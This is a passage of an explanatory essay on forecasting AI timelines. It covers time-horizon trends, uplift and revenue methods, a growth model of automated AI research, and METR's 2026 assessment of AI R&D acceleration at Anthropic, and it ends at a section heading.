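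The horizon required for an Automated Coder (AC) is a bigger problem because it is unknown. If AC requires a horizon of twenty working years instead of one, it arrives only 17 months later under steady exponential growth. But if no finite horizon is enough, no exponential curve will ever reach what AC requires. Forecasters who hold that view need a curve that steepens until the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date.

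### Curves that steepen

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that about 4. The total never exceeds 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), however many doublings follow, so the horizon becomes infinite in just over four years.

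On this curve, the AI's starting time horizon hardly affects the forecast date. Ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44, so starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter delays the date by only 11 months. With a steady five-month doubling time, the delay would be 50 months. The blogger titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The date depends largely on the forecaster's choice of curve, which titotal thought had little support in theory or in the data.

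Lifland replied for the authors. He acknowledged mistakes in the model and corrected some of them, but he defended the steepening. He argued that people can carry out projects of any length, so an AI that matches them at everything must have an unlimited horizon, which a steady doubling time never produces. The model's date for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than AC, was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he had added time for unknown errors. In August 2026 he was glad that he had added it.

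Todd describes another reason to expect the trend to steepen. Once an AI has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks, it should be able to do the same over several months. A commenter on Todd's post replied that people do not work that way, since a junior developer who becomes good at projects lasting weeks is not automatically as good as a senior developer at directing one that takes years. This objection weakens the argument for a sudden jump, but Lifland's argument about the end point does not depend on how junior developers learn.

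The curve in *AI 2027* was too steep. A commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August of that year, and Todd's figure for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was still about an hour.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested more generally whether progress had sped up. It used four measures of ability: METR's 50% horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. For the METR data, it fitted the curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line meant a steady doubling time.

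A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch judged each curve by its predictions. For METR's measure, it fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and checked them against later models. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time, until it reached the end of the data. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch also checked whether removing a single model changed the ranking.

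Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed none. A pair of straight lines fit the three best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML may differ because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not trained their models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

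A pair of straight lines and a hyperbola lead to very different forecasts. If reasoning models caused a single change of pace, as the pair of lines implies, the horizon will keep doubling at the new rate until something else changes. On a hyperbola, the horizon becomes infinite within a few years. Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate because several steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The evidence for acceleration since 2024 is good, but it gives little support to a forecast that needs the acceleration to continue.

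### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

The AI Futures Project added two other methods in August 2026, partly because of this disagreement. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies engineers' speed. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extend the trend in uplift minus one.

1. Uplift today is 2, so uplift minus one is 1.
2. A company has AC when uplift reaches 20, so uplift minus one has to reach 19.
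3. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings.
4. Each doubling takes 5 months, so AC is about 21 months away. Counted from August 2026, that is May 2028.

Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter.

| Changed estimate | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.6 | 25 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
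| Uplift minus one doubles every 7 months | 30 |

The required level was the main weakness of the time-horizon method, but it matters much less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value from the project's full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the present level of uplift and its growth, which are harder to measure than a time horizon.

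The revenue method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on ECI, and ECI was rising by about 15 points a year. Forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they think a company with AC would have. For example, if that were ten times today's revenue, the company would reach it in a year at the recent pace. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. At five times a year, reaching that level would take about 17 months.

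Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game, because customers are spending their own money. But revenue depends on prices, profit margins and what share of its computers a company uses to serve customers. Adding up several companies' revenue can also be misleading. Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total increases, even if each company continues at its old pace.

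All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, so the agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident. Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of the uplift model before he chose his inputs. The methods also share a model. Each method estimates only how much effective compute AC requires, and the shared model then predicts when a developer will have that much. If that model is wrong about the growth of effective compute, all three dates are wrong, so their agreement is better evidence about the requirement for AC than about the date.

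By November the group had inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's version of the shared model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by then, and the group moved its dates earlier. Extending the trend in staff reports of uplift now gave mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, later than most of the group's other methods. Lifland and colleagues think the assumption of steady exponential growth may be too cautious, but also that the staff reports may overstate the uplift.

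### What engineers report and what METR measured

The uplift method relies mostly on what AI companies' employees say about themselves. Employees surveyed by Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, an uplift of 4. Uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. Kokotajlo's group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. His current uplift estimate of 2 is also a compromise, between the 4 that employees reported and much lower outside estimates. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6.

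METR's experiments give a strong reason to distrust developers' reports of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had overestimated the time savings from AI by an average of 40 percentage points.

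METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original study were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. These are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as close to a lower bound. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks AI helps with most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

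A survey can show how the answers depend on the question, though it cannot replace the experiment. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Speed rises more than value because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

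The survey also allows a rough check on Kokotajlo's growth rate. The median respondent estimated, looking back, a gain in value of 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. The excess over 1 grew from 0.3 to 1, so it doubled about every seven months. At that pace AC would take 30 months instead of 21. Respondents expected a gain of only 2.5 times in March 2027, which implies much slower growth. Some of the difference may arise because the respondents are a broader group than the engineers at AI companies.

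Exaggeration distorts the forecast less if it stays constant. If Anthropic's employees always report five times the true excess over 1, then a reported uplift of 4 is really 1.6, but the doubling time of the excess is correct. The forecast is then too early by 2.3 doublings, or a little under a year at five months each. If employees exaggerate more as they grow enthusiastic about new models, the growth rate is wrong too, and the forecast could be years too early.

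### Clean tests and messy work

Unlike most jobs, the tasks behind METR's chart come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and anyone with the right skills can start one without knowing the history of a project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, but results on these tasks support a narrower conclusion.

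Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found a similar pattern across fields including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons differed greatly between fields, but many grew exponentially.

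The forecast also depends on whose working time AI is compared with. On a small set of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An AI that can do a year of a contractor's work can therefore do roughly three to ten weeks of a maintainer's. At four months per doubling, the horizon would take another 9 to 17 months, or 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, to reach a maintainer's year.

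*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such trends with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the extrapolated growth rate is too high for real work, and adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

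Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. He converted ECI scores into METR horizons instead of using the horizons METR had measured for those models, and he used little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible. If nobody can do a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over, no AI can succeed on more than 80% of them, so the 80% horizon will stay very short however capable the AI becomes. The 50% horizon is less affected by this problem.

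In its November update, METR tested messier work by asking models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. A forecaster can extend the coding trend to AC with some confidence, but forecasting a date for AI that replaces researchers also requires a trend for this kind of judgement.

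## From human programmers to AI researchers

Trends in coding give a date for the Automated Coder (AC). To get from there to a date for superintelligence, a forecaster has to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research, which affects the date more than any other estimate in the chain. According to a reader's summary of *AI 2027* in a comment on the newsletter Interconnects, humans working without AI would need perhaps five years to get from AI that can do all research engineering to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). If AI doubles the speed of research over that period, the work takes two and a half years, and if AI makes research ten times as fast, it takes six months. That is a difference of two years, whereas an error of 2.3 times in today's time horizon shifts a forecast by about five months. The speed of research also affects the time from SAR to superintelligence.

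### The growth model

Economists have a simple model of research in which ideas get harder to find, and AI forecasters have adapted it. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when better algorithms achieve the same ability with half the computation. Research takes labour (L) and computation for experiments (C). The growth rate of S is

g = k × L<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>1−α</sup> ÷ S<sup>β</sup>

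where k is a constant. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour compared with experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the next 1% improvement takes twice as much research as before (4<sup>0.5</sup>).

While humans do the research, companies sustain progress by hiring more people and buying more chips. Forecasters can use this history to estimate β. If the combined input of labour and experiments tripled every year while software efficiency also tripled, β would be 1. If the input grew only 1.7 times a year, β would be about 0.5. But deep learning has a short history, and humans have done almost all of the research, so the estimate may not hold once AI does the work.

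When AI does all the research, better software also supplies more labour. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to S. If the company buys no more chips, C stays fixed and the growth rate becomes proportional to S<sup>α−β</sup>. Progress therefore speeds up only if

α > β

which means that the extra labour from each improvement has to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Below are two invented cases in which labour and experiments matter equally (α = 0.5) and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

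| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 13% less | 15% more |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10 years |

With β at 0.3, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in under three years, and further doublings come ever faster until something outside the model stops them, such as a limit on software efficiency. If β is 0.7 instead, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so full automation of research is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

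The real condition could be easier or harder to meet. If better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as making them need less compute, L grows faster than S, which makes the condition easier to meet. So does the fact that companies keep buying chips. But L grows in proportion to S only if AI does all the research work. If people still have to do a tenth of it at their old speed, research labour can't become more than ten times as productive, however good the software gets.

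### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of how far the handover has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

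METR publicly relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each of them by the day most employees could use it, which placed them on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are added.

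METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which makes the newest scores less reliable.

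METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. In a 1.9-fold speed-up, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which agrees with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI had traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival does not explain why progress sped up again after October 2025. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, attributes progress mainly to competition between companies, another possible cause that is very hard to measure.

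Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers advance faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this either. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even researchers at both organisations, with the full evidence, were very unsure how to combine it.

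Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both estimates come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

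METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life", which they took as evidence that such contributions might come soon. So AI was making human researchers at Anthropic much faster in October 2026, but it had not replaced them.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

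Progress depends on more than the researchers, so how much faster they had become is a separate question. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated this speedup by working backwards from the doubled rate in three steps. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. **From overall progress to software.** If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose software normally accounts for half of the growth. It then has to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If it accounts for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allowed for uncertainty about METR's figures and used 2 to 3.
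2. **From software to labour.** Cotra assumed that labour and experiment computation matter equally (α = 0.5) and that experiment computation also grew at its old rate. The speed-up in software is then the square root of the uplift in labour, so the uplift has to be between 4 (2²) and 9 (3²).
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at the doubled rate. Cotra put today's figure at perhaps 10, and stressed that it was very uncertain.

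To illustrate the third step, suppose software usually triples in efficiency each year and has improved 2.5 times as fast as usual for six months. It is now three-quarters of a year ahead of its old trend, or 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been. If β is 0.3, the next improvement takes 1.28 times as much research input (2.3<sup>0.3</sup>), which requires 1.64 times as much labour (1.28²). An uplift of 6.25 was enough to make software improve 2.5 times as fast at the start, but keeping that pace now takes an uplift of about 10, or about 20 if β is 0.7.

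The weight of labour in the second step matters even more.

| Weight of labour (α) | Uplift needed for software to improve 2 times as fast | Uplift needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

A tenfold uplift means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. This helps much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the condition in the growth model, and the rate of progress could double whether or not that condition holds.

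In informal polls, which they answered by clicking on an emoji, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12. Cotra found the figure striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Data on output suggest a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the same figure. He concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, provided that each line of code was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

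Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's findings but later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), challenged the assumption that experiment computation stayed on trend. METR ruled out training computation as the cause but not experiment computation, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. In Cotra's model, doubling experiment computation halves the labour uplift required, from 4–9 to 2–4.5. In a model by Greenblatt of Redwood Research, twice the usual experiment computation speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no change in how much AI helps.

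Tadepalli also finds a large uplift implausible in itself. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. The figure corresponds to counting one researcher at seven times normal speed as 49 at normal speed. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computation. By the same arithmetic, this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12.

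The survey probably understates the uplift. OpenAI asked about replacing the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers exclude what GPT-5.2 already contributed. OpenAI may also have gained less from AI than Anthropic. Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be higher than 1.12, though not by much. His objection about the computation used for experiments is the stronger of the two. Anthropic could answer it by publishing how much computation its experiments used, without revealing the results.

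### Dating the Superhuman AI Researcher

Forecasts of when AI would take over AI research from humans differed widely before METR's assessment. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, by which he meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the same date at just under 30%, almost double his earlier estimate.

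Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues used it to date SAR by several methods.

| Method | How it works | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up, to the skill in choosing experiments that SAR needs | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
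| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the rise in how much uplift each extra point of ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Assumes a feedback loop strong enough to continue on software improvements alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

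The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the December date assumes the staff's reports are accurate, while the July date assumes AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so all of the speed-up has come since. Todd also projected Anthropic's automation data forward and got a similar result, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year.

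Most of these dates fall within a few months of each other, but almost all of the methods use METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or the reports of Anthropic's staff, so the dates don't independently confirm each other. If the company's progress since October 2025 was partly a temporary burst, most of them are too early. Several methods ignore any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. Davidson's model assumes that the loop is strong, which is the point in dispute.

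The AI Futures Project's model runs many simulated futures, each with its own values for uncertain quantities such as the returns to research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because runs that meet both conditions have slower growth than most runs that reach 1.7.

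In August, a speed-up this large had looked very unlikely under the same model. When the group rebuilt its model in late 2025, it assumed smaller speed-ups before the full automation of coding than it had for *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's settings gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so filtering discards at least 24 of every 25 simulated futures, and the February date comes from the most extreme ones. Filtering is the right procedure if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome happened to occur. If the model leaves something out, the remaining simulations may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what follows.

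Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the model, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of their leading candidates was the model's treatment of coding by AI that is close to AC. In the typical surviving run, AI in September 2026 already chooses experiments as well as a median researcher does. This could mean that AI had better judgement than the group believed in August, or that the model underestimates the effect of something else, such as nearly automated coding. It is also possible that METR's estimate is too high and the August model was closer to the truth.

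### What AI can already do in research

Much of AI research is programming, and Greenblatt reported for Redwood Research that AI could often complete very large programming tasks if the results were easy to check. He expected AI's 50% time horizon on such tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, as long as the tasks needed few new ideas.

Choosing which experiments to run is harder to check, because a company's most important choices, such as which new kind of model to develop, may take months to show results. Good choices matter in the growth model because a researcher who needs fewer experiments effectively has more computation. If AI chose experiments well enough to halve the computation they use, and labour and experiments mattered equally, software would improve about 1.4 times as fast (2<sup>0.5</sup>), even with no increase in labour.

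In one METR test, AI agents added little to what people had already achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Its "expenditure horizon" measures, in dollars, how far agents can usefully carry this kind of work. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated an expenditure horizon of only $0 to $3,000. These were preliminary runs on a program that many skilled people had already optimised, so easy improvements were scarce, but a frontier company's training methods are heavily optimised too.

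### The case for a slower handover

Sceptics of a rapid handover mostly accept that AI will do a growing share of research, but argue that something else will hold research back. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers two such obstacles: limited computation for experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation of AI.

The limit on experiments could be tighter than the growth model implies. In the model, more labour always helps, even if computation stays fixed, but a thousand brilliant researchers who share one cluster of chips may soon have nothing to do but wait for their experiments. Forethought replied that better algorithms have reduced the computation each experiment needs in the past, and concluded that this might be enough to keep progress accelerating. The reply is strongest for ideas that researchers can test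 on small models. Some improvements help small models but fail on large ones, and a company can find this out only by running an experiment that uses a lot of computation.

Training time sets a similar limit. Suppose a new generation takes eight months of research and four months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 12 months to 4.8, a 2.5-fold speed-up. If more efficient algorithms also halve the training time, it falls to 2.8 months, a 4.3-fold speed-up. Forethought expects training runs to get shorter in this way as software improves. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run. So training time slows the loop, but it probably doesn't stop it.

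The obstacles that come after SAR may be harder to overcome. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, where computers can score many of the results. A lawyer or a manager may not learn for years whether a decision was good, and AI may need data from those fields that AI research can't produce. He finds this bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it. METR's findings are no reason for someone who believed in it before November to change their mind.

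Those who expect a fast transition can reply that learning from scarce or unclear feedback is itself an AI research problem, which SAR would be better at solving than people are. Humans become good lawyers after seeing far fewer cases than an AI would need today. But nobody knows whether a solution is close. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* leaves open the possibility that automated research will only speed up progress within the present kind of AI, which might matter less than many in the industry believe.

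In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI often has to learn from actual use, and that safety limits how quickly people can allow this. Their example is self-driving cars, which took many years to move from prototypes to ordinary traffic because mistakes on the road kill people. They expect the same in other fields where errors have serious consequences, however capable the AI looks on a benchmark.

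This argument is weak for SAR, since AI research takes place mostly inside computers and a failed experiment injures nobody. It is stronger for superintelligence, which has to surpass people at medicine and engineering as well as programming. Even there, it applies more to how quickly people adopt AI than to how capable AI is, and the two are easy to confuse. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted an increase in AI research capacity within ten years that a commenter calculated at 95 trillion times. The commenter asked why the author would bet only that the American economy would grow by 10% in one of the next fifteen years. Either the author was less confident in the prediction than the post suggested, or expected the rest of the economy to hold AI back.

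The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he thinks that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. He argues that they show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, and that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, than believers expect.

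Google DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but its Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn of 2026. Tadepalli argues that if AI's help with research were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead in unreleased models.

If the step from AC to SAR would take humans five years, and AI never gets any better at helping, the disagreement over the speed-up changes the forecast by less than two years. The step would take just under three years at the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR, and about four and a half at the 1.1-fold speed-up that Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey. A forecaster who expects it to take only a few months has to assume that the speed-up keeps growing, and a sceptic who expects it to take decades has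 to argue that humans alone would need much longer than five years.

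## Combining the steps into probabilities and revising them

After working through the steps, a forecaster must combine several uncertain estimates into one probability for each year. The estimates change as evidence comes in, and readers have to judge whether each new date is a better forecast than the last.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose superintelligence by 2035 requires five things: enough computing power, AI that does all the coding, AI that chooses good experiments, a feedback loop that sustains itself, and skills that carry over from AI research to other fields. If each has an 80% chance by 2035 and they are independent, the chance of all five is only 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

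The 33% from multiplying five 80% chances is too low if the steps have a common cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95% chance if it is fast and 65% if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all five rises to 44%, the average of 0.95<sup>5</sup> and 0.65<sup>5</sup>. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the chance of all five is 80%.

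A forecaster can also count the same obstacle twice. If the fifth step cannot happen without the other four, an 80% chance of the fifth by 2035 already accounts for them and should not be multiplied by their probabilities. The right figure to multiply is each step's probability given that all the earlier ones have happened. This is often higher than it first seems, because if AI is doing all the coding by 2030, AI research is probably going well in other ways too.

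A list of steps also describes only one route. If a different kind of AI, which needs none of these steps, has an independent 20% chance of reaching superintelligence by 2035, the total rises from 33% to 46% (1 − 0.67 × 0.8). But the list may have left out an obstacle, and adding a sixth step with an 80% chance of success would lower the 33% to 26%.

### Adding the durations

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a probability for one date. A distribution over dates is easier to get by adding up the durations of the stages. In this invented example, the first stage runs from the end of 2026 to the Automated Coder (AC), and the second runs from AC to superintelligence.

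| Stage | Quick | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AC | 1 year (30%) | 2 years (40%) | 5 years (30%) |
| From AC to superintelligence | 1 year (55%) | 3 years (25%) | 10 years (20%) |

There are nine combinations. If the stages are independent, the chance of each combination is the product of its two probabilities.

| Total time | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16.5% | 16.5% |
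| 3 years | 22% | 38.5% |
| 4 years | 7.5% | 46% |
| 5 years | 10% | 56% |
| 6 years | 16.5% | 72.5% |
| 8 years | 7.5% | 80% |
| 11 years | 6% | 86% |
| 12 years | 8% | 94% |
| 15 years | 6% | 100% |

The median duration is two years for the first stage and one year for the second. Adding them gives three years, or the end of 2029, but superintelligence has only a 38.5% chance of arriving by then. The median for both stages together is five years, or the end of 2031. Adding medians usually gives too early a date when the durations are skewed, because a slow stage adds far more time than a quick one saves. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* similarly warns that running the project's computer model once, with every input at its median, sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many runs.

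Correlation between the lengths of the two stages makes very early and very late dates more likely. If both stages depend on the supply of chips, a quick first stage will tend to be followed by a quick second one. With the strongest possible correlation, the chance of superintelligence within three years rises from 38.5% to 55%, and the chance of a fifteen-year wait rises from 6% to 20%.

With more stages, forecasters use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, works out the date, and repeats this thousands of times. They can also correct individual runs. Lifland and colleagues described in August 2026 how Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project did this. He thought the project's model allowed some implausibly long transitions from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) because it left out AI's help with designing and making chips,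 so he capped the transition at ten, five or two years in three-quarters of the runs. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case the model had left out some bottleneck.

### Allowing for a wrong model

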